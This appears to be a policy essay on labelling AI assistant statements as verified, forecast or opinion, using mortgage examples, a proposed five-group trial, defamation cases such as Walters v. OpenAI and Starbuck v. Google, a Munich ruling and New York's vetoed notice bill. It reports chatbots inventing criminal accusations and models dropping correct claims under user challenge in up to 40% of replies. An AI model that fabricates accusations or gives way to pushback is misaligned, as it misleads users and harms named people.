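Cookie notices and alarms are only loosely comparable to labels. A cookie notice interrupts someone who wants to read something else, and an alarm requires someone who is already busy to act, whereas a label sits beside the sentence the borrower came to read. Readers lose nothing by ignoring a notice that appears on every answer, because it doesn't help them tell one answer from another. A label that appears only on unchecked claims remains useful however many times they see it.

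The headline experiment offers some evidence that people don't quickly tire of warnings. Participants saw 12 "FALSE" stamps among 32 headlines, and on average the stamps still cut sharing by nearly half. But that experiment took place in a single sitting, and none of the experiments on assistants followed people for months. People may pay less attention to a mark as it becomes familiar, so CCIA may well be right about a notice that never changes.

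Company reports show how a label can become nearly universal. Many companies list the words, such as "expect" or "believe", that identify their forward-looking statements. In a sample of 132,303 annual reports, de la Parra found that the share with such a list rose from 13% to 91% over about two decades, so having one no longer sets careful companies apart.

Letting the model decide when to warn creates the opposite problem, because the warnings appear irregularly. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models by having simulated users challenge their answers. The models then pointed to an outside expert or source in 57% of replies about health advice but only 33% of those about financial advice. A borrower who sometimes sees "consult a mortgage adviser" could reasonably take its absence as reassurance. The models also gave up their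 original claim in about 15% of replies, ranging from 0.8% for GPT-5.2 to 40% for a small DeepSeek model. If a borrower's objection alone can make the assistant withdraw a "verified" fact, the borrower will learn that the label means little. The software should therefore attach and remove labels according to the evidence, regardless of what the model writes next.

### Reading with a market and reading alone

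Not every investor has to read a company's warnings because, as Easterbrook noted in *Asher*, the professional traders who do read them set the share price. Suppose the invented company warns that a customer providing 40% of its sales may leave. Analysts read the warning and lower their estimates, professional investors sell, and the share price falls from $20 to $18. Someone who buys the next day without opening the report pays $18, and so benefits from other people having read it. This protection is incomplete because prices can be slow to reflect a changed warning.

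A borrower who asks an AI assistant about mortgages gets little protection from expert scrutiny. Fixed mortgage rates partly reflect what professionals expect the central bank to do, so a borrower who believes an overoptimistic forecast still chooses among rates that better-informed people helped to set. But those rates don't protect the borrower from a false claim that Lender X is cheapest, or from advice that ignores the borrower's income. No analyst sees the assistant's private answer, and the borrower may apply for the loan within the hour.

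Asay and Hales's experiment is more relevant to assistants than to the stock market because its participants valued the company on their own, with no market price to correct them. In a real market, a disclaimer that most small investors fail to use may still be effective if professionals use it, whereas an assistant's label has to work for the person reading it.

### A test before a label becomes compulsory

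US judges decide whether a company's warning is meaningful by reading it, without testing whether it changes anyone's decision. A regulator of assistants should require an experiment before it fixes the wording and design of a label. It would assign people at random to five groups:

| Group | What participants see | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | The question and the open web | Shows whether the assistant helps at all |
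| Plain answer | An answer without marks | Gives the starting point |
| General notice | The same answer with "outputs may be inaccurate" | Sets the result that labels have to beat |
| "Verified" marks only | The same answer with marks on checked facts | Shows what readers infer from a missing mark |
| Full labels | The same answer with every sentence labelled, including "unchecked claim" | Tests the proposal |

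The participants should resemble the product's users, and the labels should be wrong as often as those from the provider's real system. As in Bo and colleagues' experiment, participants should answer before and after seeing the assistant's answer, and receive a bonus for good decisions. The researchers should record clicks and searches rather than rely on what people say they checked.

The outcome to measure is correct reliance, meaning that people act on sound statements and do not act on unsound ones. Remembering that a sentence had a "forecast" label does not count. Each kind of statement needs its own task:

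- **Facts.** Participants choose a lender after reading a claim like (2), which is true for some of them and false for others.
- **Forecasts.** Participants choose between the two-year and five-year fixes in the earlier example, with £1,500 or £3,000 at stake. The two-year fix is the better bet only if the chance of two cuts is above 67%, so people who understand the forecast should choose it when the assistant gives 80% and reject it at 50%.
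- **Opinions.** Participants receive a household budget that cannot absorb a higher payment in two years, and the test is whether they notice that advice like (5) does not suit it.

The share of false statements in the test matters as much as the tasks. Suppose people act on 90% of true statements and 70% of false ones without labels, and on 85% and 40% with them. If half the statements are false, as in the medical experiments, labels raise correct reliance (acting on true statements and ignoring false ones) from 60% to 72.5%. If only a tenth are false, labels reduce it from 84% to 82.5%, because the additional true statements people ignore outnumber the false ones they stop acting on. The test should therefore use the assistant's real error rate. The regulator should also decide beforehand how much worse it is to act on a false statement than to ignore a true one. If it is five times worse,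 the labels in this example do more good than harm even when only a tenth of the statements are false.

A label could pass if it meets three conditions:

1. Correct reliance is at least three percentage points higher than with the general notice, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely above zero.
2. People do not act on false unmarked or "unchecked" statements more often than people who see the plain answer.
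3. People do not check important claims less often, unless their decisions improve anyway.

This needs more people than most of the existing studies had. An 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 70% to 75% requires about (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250 independent decisions per group. If one person's decisions have a correlation of 0.20, as Villavicencio and colleagues assumed, eight of them provide about as much information as 3.3 independent ones. Each group would then need about 375 people, compared with their 48. At their rate of pay and session length, payments to participants in all five groups would total about $9,000, which is trivial for a large provider.

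Some participants should keep using the labelled assistant and repeat the test after three months, to see whether the effect fades. After launch, the regulator can monitor real conversations. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) classifies 489,283 exchanges by whether the user next accepts the answer, checks it ("Where does it say that?") or challenges it. If users check unchecked claims less often after the labels arrive, the regulator should rerun the experiment and be ready to change the design.

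## Who answers when a labelled statement is wrong

Companies attach cautions to their forecasts because investors can sue over forecasts that fail. A safe harbor helps only speakers who would otherwise face liability, so a legislature that wants to reward AI providers for labelling should first find out what liability they already face for wrong answers. In the United States, that depends on whether the answer was a statement of fact or a forecast, and on whom it harmed.

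### What existing law covers

Suppose one borrower takes the two-year fix because of sentence (3), but the cuts never come and the choice costs them £3,000. Another believes sentence (2) and pays Lender X more than Lender Y would have charged. In a third chat, the assistant also falsely says that regulators fined Lender Y for fraud.

Defamation law protects reputations, so it helps only Lender Y, and not the borrowers, because the assistant wrote nothing about them. Statement (3) damages nobody's reputation, but a forecast could be defamatory if it implied a damaging fact about the present. "Lender Y will be insolvent by June" probably implies one, by the reasoning the Supreme Court applied to opinions in *Milkovich*.

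Negligent misrepresentation suits the borrowers better. In most states, a business that carelessly supplies false information can owe compensation to someone who justifiably relied on it and lost money. Courts usually limit the claim to statements about past or present facts. Many limit it to people the speaker meant to guide, which excludes most newspaper readers but perhaps not someone who has just described their finances to an assistant. The borrower who believed (2) has an arguable case, but the one who believed (3) probably doesn't, unless the provider misdescribed the forecast's basis, for example by attributing it to market prices that the assistant never looked up.

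Product liability can make a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. Courts have been reluctant to apply it to information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a publisher strictly liable to readers who had relied on its mushroom guide and become seriously ill. Courts may come to treat AI assistants differently. But product liability rarely covers purely financial losses, so it matters more for medical answers than for answers about mortgages.

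Consumer-protection law covers what companies tell customers about their own products. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices without proving that the company meant to deceive, and many states let consumers sue under similar laws. In 2025 the FTC finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised an "AI lawyer". The order prohibited deceptive claims and required a payment. A "verified" label is also a claim about the product, because the provider is saying that a check took place.

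| Law | Who could use it | False fact | Bad forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defamation | The person or business described | Yes, if it harms a reputation | Only if it implies a damaging fact |
| Negligent misrepresentation | Someone who relied on the answer and lost money | Possibly | Rarely, unless its stated basis is false |
| Product liability | Someone whom the product injured | Unlikely for a financial loss | Unlikely for a financial loss |
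| Consumer protection | Regulators and, in many states, consumers | Possibly, especially if labelled "verified" | If the provider misdescribed how reliable its forecasts are |

A listed company can face a fraud claim over a forecast, but an AI provider faces very little liability for the forecasts its assistant makes. A safe harbor for labelled forecasts would therefore give the provider little reason to label them. Providers face more legal risk from false statements of fact, which the securities safe harbor deliberately leaves unprotected.

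Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) might block some of these claims. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, but it does not protect content that the service helped create. A search engine that lists a lender's page is therefore protected, whereas most of an assistant's answer seems not to be, because the assistant composes its own sentences. Providers can argue that a model only reworks what other people wrote, and this argument is strongest when the assistant quotes a page word for word.

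Courts have hardly begun to settle who is liable when a labelled statement is wrong. The US law firm Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) describes *Bouck*, in which a court let claims proceed on the theory that a platform's generative AI tools can make it a "creator" of unlawful content. Other courts need not follow that ruling. However they rule on AI-generated answers, a "verified" label is the provider's own statement, so Section 230 should not protect the label even when it is attached to a quotation.

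### Walters v. OpenAI

Frederick Riehl, a journalist, was researching a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had filed against Washington State's attorney general. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) recounts that Riehl pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and received an accurate summary. He then gave it a link to the complaint. ChatGPT replied that it could not open documents online, but after repeated requests it produced a summary anyway. According to this second summary, the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT identified as the foundation's treasurer, of embezzlement. The real lawsuit contained no such accusation. Riehl already had a copy of the complaint and established within about 90 minutes that the summary was false.

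Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia, and in May 2025 Judge Cason ruled for the company without a trial. A statement can be defamatory only if a reader could reasonably take it as stating actual facts. Cason found that a reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the summary that way, because ChatGPT had displayed messages that it could not read the link and that its knowledge cutoff was before the lawsuit began. Riehl had also received "repeated disclaimers warning that mistaken output was a real possibility", according to the order, as quoted by AEI, a Washington think tank.

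Walters also argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product that it knew would invent things. The court answered that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however much care it took, which is strict liability rather than negligence. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done, and did not challenge testimony from OpenAI's expert that the company's efforts to prevent errors were industry-leading. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Walters conceded having suffered no damage.

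These facts favoured OpenAI so heavily that the case settles little. *Defamation in the AI Age*, by the law firm Haynes Boone, lists situations the case leaves open, including when a reader believes the output and when a person has already complained to the company. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Goldman observes that if general disclaimers are enough to defeat defamation claims, lawsuits of this kind are finished. Goldman also worries that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard a court would use to judge whether it took enough care.

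Courts should hesitate to give general disclaimers that much weight. Riehl had the original document and a professional habit of checking, whereas many of the users F-Secure surveyed seldom check a confident answer. Inforrm, a media-law blog, expects that as people trust AI more, it will become harder to assume that users doubt what they read. Reason's *Large Libel Models*, a series of legal posts, argues that a statement can be defamatory even if readers know the risk of error is considerable. It quotes a warning from OpenAI's own report on GPT-4 that "hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful".

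Under the reasoning in *Walters*, a "verified" label would increase a provider's risk of liability. General warnings helped OpenAI because they gave Riehl a reason to doubt the whole answer. A "verified" label on a false sentence removes that reason, so the provider has a weaker defence than a competitor that prints one warning under everything. An "unchecked claim" label should reduce the risk, since it warns the reader about that specific sentence. Providers would therefore have a legal incentive to label as few statements as possible "verified".

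### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, learned in December 2023 that Google's chatbot Bard was wrongly connecting him with a white supremacist. He complained publicly on X, tagging Google and its chief executive, and a Google employee contacted him that day. In February 2024 she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Google combined Bard with its newer Gemini system the same month. Google's legal department received two written complaints from Starbuck, dated 31 July and 12 August 2025. His lawsuit concerns 22 statements that Google's AI tools allegedly produced from 14 August onwards, many of which falsely attribute sexual offences or criminal convictions to him. Google does not contend that any of the statements is true.

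Google asked the Delaware court to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* before any exchange of evidence, and on 24 July 2026 the court refused (Adams, 2026). The court accepted the complaint's allegations as true for now and asked only whether Starbuck could possibly win, which is a very low bar. Google had also assumed for this motion that AI output can be defamatory. Google based its motion on publication, actual malice and damages, so the court did not rule on Section 230.

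Publication means that someone other than Starbuck received the statements. Two people had approached Starbuck about things they had read in Google's AI tools. According to the complaint, one of the tools had also generated the claim that 2,843,917 users had received false information about him. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to distrust everything its AI wrote about him except this figure. Adams replied that the figure might be right and that a judge may not assume otherwise at this stage.

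Google relied on *Walters* and on its own disclaimers. Adams distinguished *Walters* because the Georgia court had ruled after seeing evidence of what Riehl read and believed, and because Delaware law does not require proof that the recipient believed the statement. Adams left the effect of disclaimers open because Starbuck's complaint did not mention them and the court had no evidence of what the warnings said, how prominent they were or which users saw them. Google may therefore raise the defence again once that evidence exists.

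To prove actual malice, Starbuck will eventually have to show what the people responsible for the output knew, since a company has no state of mind apart from its staff. The court had not seen either of the two complaints, but Adams found it possible that they identified the same 22 statements, reached the right people and led to no correction. Adams also would not assume that the legal department was the wrong recipient, because managing such tools is "certainly a team effort".

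Adams also treated an answer from Google's AI as supporting Starbuck's case. The answer described the AI as deliberately engineered to damage him, and Adams would not rule out that the system could examine its own design and report it accurately. That decision may be correct under Delaware's rules for early motions, but the answer is poor evidence of what Google did, because a language model can produce a fluent description of how it was built without access to the facts. Google's internal messages and records of corrections would be much better evidence, and Starbuck can now ask for them.

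### The Munich ruling and the Illinois case

A German court has gone further than either American one. In January 2026 someone searched Google for the name of a Munich publishing business and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview, a summary that Google shows with its search results, began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. It then listed features of the alleged scam and advised readers what to do. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning about a different company, and that warning did not mention the publishers.

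The publishers' lawyers emailed a complaint to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to a web form, which they used. A search on 10 February produced much the same text. On 28 May, the Regional Court of Munich I issued an interim injunction against most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation (LG München I, 2026). German law does not require proof of fault for such an order, so the court did not have to decide what anyone at Google knew.

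Germany's highest civil court had earlier given search engines considerable protection because they cannot investigate every page they list. The Munich judges held that this reasoning does not extend to AI Overviews, which combine and evaluate pages in new sentences. They treated those sentences as Google's own statements. Google could check them by comparing the summary with its sources, without contacting the people who wrote the pages. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood "ordinary enough" but does not consider the theory of liability ordinary.

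Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court answered that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if further research would expose it. It compared users with people who read only a newspaper's front page, and noted that the overview contained no hint that it might be unreliable. Google's argument would also make the product less useful, because a summary saves little time if readers must check every link behind it. The judges did not have to decide whether a clear warning next to the false sentence would have changed the result.

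The publishers lost part of their case, over a claim that they worked with a debt-collection firm, because the court did not consider it damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publishers had not shown that it was false. Google said in June that it would appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*), and no appeal decision seems to have followed yet. The question is open even within Germany. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) discusses the judgment as part of an emerging debate, alongside a Berlin court's decision only days later. If the Munich ruling stands, Google could withdraw AI Overviews from Germany and keep its search engine there. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) points out that a chatbot company has no such option, because the generated answers are the service.

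A federal court in Illinois may decide directly whether disclaimers protect Google. Jimmy Keene, whose life inspired the television series *Black Bird*, sued over an AI Overview that allegedly described him as serving a life sentence for multiple murders. *Parties Brief Court On AI Overview Murder Defamation Case Issues* (Mealey's, 2025) reported in November that a motion to dismiss was pending. In January, according to Law360's *Google* (2026), the company argued that its disclaimers would keep ordinary users from believing that AI Overviews convey facts. The court does not seem to have ruled yet. After the Munich judgment, Google said that it works to ensure the "overwhelming majority" of these responses are accurate. A judge could reasonably ask why ordinary users should disbelieve a summary that Google describes that way.

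### What would count as actual knowledge

The knowledge route in US securities law requires investors to prove an executive's actual knowledge that a statement was false. This is harder to prove than actual malice, because actual malice also covers recklessness. No executive of an AI provider reads the borrower's answer before the borrower does, so providers would almost never lose if a legislature copied the route word for word. The legislature would need a substitute for the executive's knowledge.

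| Possible substitute | Equivalent at the invented company | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model's low internal confidence in the sentence | The finance chief's private doubts about the $500 million | A low score is often wrong |
| The provider's measured error rates | A record of how often past forecasts failed | It does not identify which statement is false |
| A complaint about the statement | A message saying that the largest customer has left | It comes after someone has read the statement, and it may be mistaken |

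A model's low internal confidence in a sentence does not amount to knowledge that the sentence is false, even though the model wrote it. In the earlier example, a provider labelled 912 sentences "verified" and 30 of them were false. If the model's internal confidence were below 20% for 40% of the false sentences and 5% of the true ones, 12 false sentences and 44 true ones would have low scores. A court that treated a low score as knowledge of falsity would be wrong about 44 of those 56 sentences. A low score is much weaker evidence than the finance chief has after reading that the largest customer has left. It is a good reason to check a sentence again, and ignoring it may be careless. It is also hard to attribute a score to the company if nobody there ever saw it.

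For the reason the court gave in *Walters*, a general error rate does not show that a speaker knew a particular statement was false. A finance chief who knows that one forecast in five is wrong does not know that this year's is one of them. But error rates are better evidence when they are more specific. Suppose a provider's own audit finds that 40% of its "verified" statements about lenders' prices are false. The provider still does not know whether (2) is false, but it does know that the word "verified" is misleading on statements of that kind. The securities statute covers statements the speaker knows are misleading as well as those it knows are false. A legislature could treat audit results as knowledge that the label is misleading, even though they do not prove whether any individual statement is false.

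The same reasoning applies to forecasts. If a provider's audits show that its interest-rate forecasts are no better than chance, the provider knows that presenting them as informed estimates is misleading. But punishing providers for what their audits reveal would give them a reason not to run any, so the audits would have to be compulsory.

A complaint is the closest equivalent to an executive's knowledge because it concerns a particular claim. Both *Starbuck* and the Munich case show how a complaint can get lost inside a large company. A statute could avoid much of the argument about what the company knew by requiring each provider to publish one address for complaints and treating anything that arrives there as known to the company. LG München I considered that a duty to check might begin only with a complaint. Even then, the court would not limit that duty to obvious violations, since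 Google could compare its text with its sources in any case.

A complaint alone should not count as proof, because Lender X's competitors would have a reason to report (2) as false even if it were true. The provider's knowledge should begin when it has checked the complaint, or when a fixed period for checking has passed. The duty also has to cover the claim, not just its wording, because a model can repeat a false accusation in new sentences. The text in the Munich case had changed by the time of the judgment, but the court still saw a risk that the old statements would return.

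Complaints work poorly for private chats. Lender Y may never learn what an assistant told a borrower, and by the time anyone complains, the first borrower has probably signed. Complaints work even worse for forecasts. Nobody can show in December that (3) is false, although someone could point out that the central bank ruled out cuts last week. The provider would then know that the forecast's basis had gone, much as the company would after receiving the message about the largest customer.

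### Can a model sincerely hold an opinion?

Under *Omnicare*, a speaker can be liable for an opinion they do not hold. To apply that rule to (5), "A two-year fix suits you better than a five-year one", a court would have to decide whether the model believed its advice.

The Munich judges touched on this question when Google invoked freedom of expression. They wrote that an AI-generated opinion is the result of an algorithm and does not express anyone's "acquired conviction" (in the English wording that Techdirt reproduces), so they gave Google's free-speech interest less weight. They still classed the statement that the publisher was "known for dubious business practices" as an opinion, because it mixed judgement with fact and the judgement dominated. They prohibited it anyway, because it rested on a connection with other companies for which there was no evidence. This reasoning closely resembles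 the false-supporting-fact ground in *Omnicare*, and it did not require anyone to hold the opinion.

Research gives little reason to rely on models' answers about belief. In 2025 Suzgun and colleagues introduced the KaBLE benchmark. One of its tasks gives a model the statement "I believe that X" followed by the question "Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is "yes" whether or not X is true, but models answered "no" more often when X was false. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, repeated this task with ten open models, 1,000 statements and 18 ways of expressing belief.

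The results depended heavily on the wording. With "I believe", the models' accuracy was 28 percentage points higher for true statements than for false ones. With "I vaguely remember", the gap was 50 points, but with "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false statements. The models' written reasoning suggests why. In about 43% of the sampled answers, a model mainly checked whether the statement was true, which was not the question. On false statements, those answers were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the others.

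The models' accuracy on false statements averaged 48.3% for "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". It rose to 80.7% when Nguyen and Salim added an instruction not to fact-check, and fell to 37.2% when they added one requiring it. They conclude that the models can do the task but often confuse it with another one. They tested no closed commercial models, so current assistants may do better.

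These tests concern the user's beliefs, so they cannot show whether a model has any of its own. They matter for labels because an assistant has to distinguish "you told me you expect rates to fall" from "rates will fall". They also suggest that a court would learn little by asking a model whether it sincerely holds (5). If one instruction can change whether a model acknowledges a belief the user has just stated, its report of its own belief probably also depends on how the question is worded.

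There is a good case for dropping the sincerity test. The borrower loses the same amount whether or not the model "meant" its advice. Sincerity matters for executives partly because they can profit from knowing more than they disclose, and a court can look for that motive in emails and share sales. A model has no shares to sell, but its provider has motives, such as keeping users happy or earning commission from Lender X, and a court can examine those without asking what the model believed. It can also ask whether the answer had a reasonable basis and whether it left out facts the borrower would have wanted.

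Defenders of a sincerity test can reply that it catches speakers whose words differ from their own estimates, and that for a model this difference may be measurable. Suppose the provider's records contain the system's estimate of a 30% chance of two rate cuts, but the assistant wrote that they were "likely". On the US intelligence scale, "likely" means at least 55%, so the answer overstated the estimate by at least 25 percentage points. If an auditor found the same pattern in hundreds of forecasts, the provider would need to explain it, whether or not the model believes anything.

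This is a sound use of a model's internal estimates, provided that they come from a separate forecasting step that uses the same documents as the answer. An auditor can't use the probability that the model assigns to the word "likely", because that is not its probability that the central bank will cut rates twice. A provider could avoid creating embarrassing records by skipping the forecasting step, so a law would have to require a recorded estimate for every labelled forecast. Training the model to raise its estimates to match its confident prose would also close the gap, but its forecast scores would get worse.

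## Choosing between a mandate, a shield and a voluntary standard

A legislature that wants assistants to label their statements could require providers to do it or shield those that do from lawsuits. It could also publish a voluntary standard and act only against companies that falsely claim to follow it. New York's legislature passed a bill requiring something much simpler than labels, but the governor vetoed it in November 2026.

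### New York's accuracy notice

In April 2024 a tipster sent an Albany news outlet a screenshot of Meta's chatbot describing sexual harassment by a state legislator. The incident never happened. Reporters then entered the names of more than a dozen legislators with the words "sexual harassment". For most, the chatbot invented allegations, investigations and punishments, according to City & State's *Meta AI falsely claims lawmakers were accused of sexual harassment* (2024). It also mentioned a scandal around a state senator who does not exist. When reporters asked directly whether a legislator had been accused, it often replied correctly that it could find no such information.

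The chatbot had invented allegations against Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assembly Member Clyde Vanel, who led the panels that handle AI bills. In May 2024 they introduced legislation requiring a notice that a chatbot's results "may be inaccurate and/or inappropriate", with penalties of up to $100,000 (City & State, 2024). The Senate passed its version, but the Assembly adjourned without a vote. Gonzalez and Vanel tried again in 2025, and the Senate voted 60–1 in favour that March, according to Byte Back's *Analyzing New York's Generative AI Warnings Bill* (2025).

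The final text, the New York State Assembly's *Notices on generative artificial intelligence systems* (2025), requires only that anyone who owns, licenses or operates a generative AI system "clearly and conspicuously display a notice" on its user interface that its outputs "may be inaccurate". The penalty is up to $1,000 per violation, and each user who gets no notice counts as a separate violation. Byte Back describes the earlier penalty as $25 per user or $100,000, whichever was less. For a provider that failed to notify a million users, the maximum rose from $100,000 to $1 billion, even though the legislature had softened the bill's title from "warnings" to "notices".

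The Assembly passed the bill, A3411-B, on 28 January 2026 and the Senate passed it on 9 March (BillSponsor, *New York Assembly Bill 3411*). A lawyer told Pluribus News that it would probably be the first such law in the country (*N.Y. lawmakers pass chatbot disclosure requirement*). Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it on 20 November. It was one of 21 bills in her first batch of vetoes that year (Clark, 2026, *Full list*).

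Hochul said she supported "thoughtful, smart guardrails on AI" but objected to an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" that covered every generative system regardless of context. She thought the bill might violate free-speech protections because it would have applied to artistic work that nobody expects to be factual. *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) adds that groups representing OpenAI, Meta and other technology firms lobbied against the bill, and that Netflix and the Motion Picture Association also lobbied her on it.

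The bill's notice would have changed little for most users. ChatGPT already displays one, though Grok users would have seen something new because X's chatbot keeps its warning in the terms of service. The notice would not have prevented the incident that inspired the bill. Meta's chatbot invented the allegations even though, according to what the company told City & State in 2024, the product already warned people about inaccurate or inappropriate outputs.

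### Which objections survive the final wording

When the trade association CCIA asked the governor for a veto in August 2026, it criticized a requirement to "consistently apprise" users that outputs may be "inaccurate and/or inappropriate". That language comes from an earlier draft, the New York State Assembly's *Warnings on generative artificial intelligence systems* (2025). The Assembly replaced it on 9 June 2025, according to the bill history published by Plural Policy. CCIA (2025) had sent legislators almost the same letter twelve days before the change, so some of the objections in its veto request were more than fourteen months out of date.

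NetChoice, another technology trade association, also addressed the earlier draft, calling the warning requirement vague, the definition of AI too broad and the whole bill a First Amendment problem. The Business Council's *S934-A (Gonzalez) / A3411-B (Vanel)* discusses the final version, though it still includes a complaint about the word "inappropriate", which had been deleted.

| Objection | Does it apply to the final text? |
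|---|---|
| "Inappropriate" is undefined | No, the word is gone |
| A voice assistant might have to repeat the warning before every response | Mostly no, because "consistently apprise" is gone, but the text still doesn't say how to "display" a notice on a phone call |
| "Conspicuously" is undefined | Yes |
| Nobody can tell what counts as one "instance" of a violation | Yes |
| The penalty ignores whether anyone was harmed | Yes |
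| The bill covers image generators and companies' internal tools | Yes |
| The state would be compelling speech | Yes, though the shorter message is easier to defend |

A legislature could fix most of the remaining problems in a few lines. Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill* (2026) points out that New York's 2025 law on algorithmic pricing defines a "clear and conspicuous" disclosure as one that appears at or near the price, in the same medium, and in wording the average consumer can easily see and understand. The AI bill could have used that definition. Vanel believed he had already worked out language with the industry "flexible enough to accommodate different types of platforms". After the veto, he hoped to agree on a compromise in 2027, since he and the governor might disagree only about how to make the disclosure.

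The Business Council suggested following Colorado, where companies must tell consumers that they are dealing with an AI system unless this would be obvious to a reasonable person. That would replace the bill's purpose, because a borrower who opens an AI assistant already knows it is an AI and needs to know which of its statements to rely on.

The most important objection for labels comes from the American Fintech Council, a trade group for financial technology companies and banks. Its letter *NY* (2026) argues that a warning that everything "may be inaccurate" provides "little practical guidance regarding when caution is warranted", and that customers might ignore it or distrust correct information about their own accounts. This is a good argument against a general notice, but it supports marking individual statements, since a "verified" label on an account balance would tell customers which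 information they can trust.

The council also wanted an exemption for ordinary customer-service tools that existing laws regulate. A legislature should be careful with that request, because Lender X has more reason than the maker of any general assistant to have its chatbot write sentence (2), that Lender X has the cheapest two-year fix.

### When the government can require a disclosure

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, so courts usually demand a strong justification for a law that dictates a message. The main exception comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require the missing information. Under *Zauderer*, a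 state can make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception, and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) shows the limits of the exception. California required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Supreme Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject. California also required unlicensed centres to disclose, in as many as 13 languages, that they had no licence. That disclosure was a fact about the centres themselves, but the Court found that California had shown only a hypothetical harm and that the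 requirement was too burdensome.

CCIA overstated the test when it told the governor that courts permit compulsory warnings only when the science is "absolute and incontrovertible", as with cigarettes. The disclosure in *Zauderer* concerned legal costs and involved no science, and the Court in *NIFLA* said it was not questioning purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

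Appeals courts have recently been hostile to laws that make speakers classify content. In *Book People v. Wong* (2024), the Fifth Circuit blocked a Texas law requiring booksellers to rate the sexual content of books they sold to schools. The court rejected Texas's argument that the ratings were factual, because booksellers would have to weigh context to produce them. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that social media companies report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court thought the requirement compelled companies to express views on contested subjects.

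The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Volokh v. James* (2025) offers a way around some of these difficulties. After a racist mass shooting in Buffalo, the state of New York required social media networks to publish a policy on how they respond to reports of "hateful conduct", a term the statute defined. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who runs a blog with reader comments, sued along with two video platforms. The court said that if the law required networks to adopt the state's definition, it would face at least intermediate scrutiny, a demanding test, and would fail. If networks could describe their own policies in their own terms, *Zauderer* would apply and the law would survive. The Second Circuit asked New York's highest court which reading was correct.

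FIRE, representing the challengers, took a harder line in its *Supplemental Letter Brief regarding NetChoice decision* (2024), arguing that New York was "commandeering websites' editorial processes". It relied on the Supreme Court's rule that the government may not alter a private speaker's editorial choices. AI providers could make the same argument about labels, but a sentence nobody at the company wrote or read less clearly reflects an editorial choice. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

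These limits also apply to securities regulation. The SEC once required companies to state that certain products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'", referring to minerals that finance armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), the D.C. Circuit struck down this requirement. The SEC could make companies report where their minerals came from, but it could not make them describe their products in language that implied moral blame.

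### Four labels under the test

A court would probably uphold a law requiring a **general notice** on a consumer assistant. "Outputs may be inaccurate" is true of every current product, takes up one line and responds to a documented harm. Troutman Pepper Locke reports that a federal district court upheld New York's pricing law, which requires sellers to state "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data", though an appeal was pending in March 2026. The case for requiring a notice on a tool that draws dragons is much weaker, because nobody expects those pictures to be accurate and the notice would prevent no deception. Hochul's constitutional concern seems well founded for such tools.

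The "forecast" label on sentence (3), which predicts two rate cuts by next summer, is nearly as safe. It means that the decisions lie in the future, which hardly anyone would dispute. But a provider would have to classify every sentence of every answer, and many are less clear than (3). *Volokh* suggests letting each provider publish its own definition of a forecast and explain how it applies it. Two assistants might then mark the same sentence differently, however, and a borrower comparing them would learn less from either.

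The **"opinion" label** carries much more risk, because the government would tell a speaker how to characterise its own claim. "A $15 minimum wage would destroy jobs" is a forecast to an economist with data, a settled fact to some politicians and an ideological opinion to others. If a regulator could punish the provider for choosing the wrong label, the provider would in effect be adopting the state's view of which political claims evidence can settle. The label resembles the ratings in *Book People*, and a court would probably apply a stricter test than *Zauderer*. Limiting the rule to loans and similar products would remove most of the controversy, but someone would still have to judge whether "overpriced" in (6) is an opinion.

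A drafter can avoid much of this by requiring the service to disclose facts about itself instead of characterising its statements. "We don't know your income or plans" and "Lender X pays us a commission" are both purely factual. Either would do more than the word "opinion" to help a borrower judge the advice in (5) that a two-year fix suits them better.

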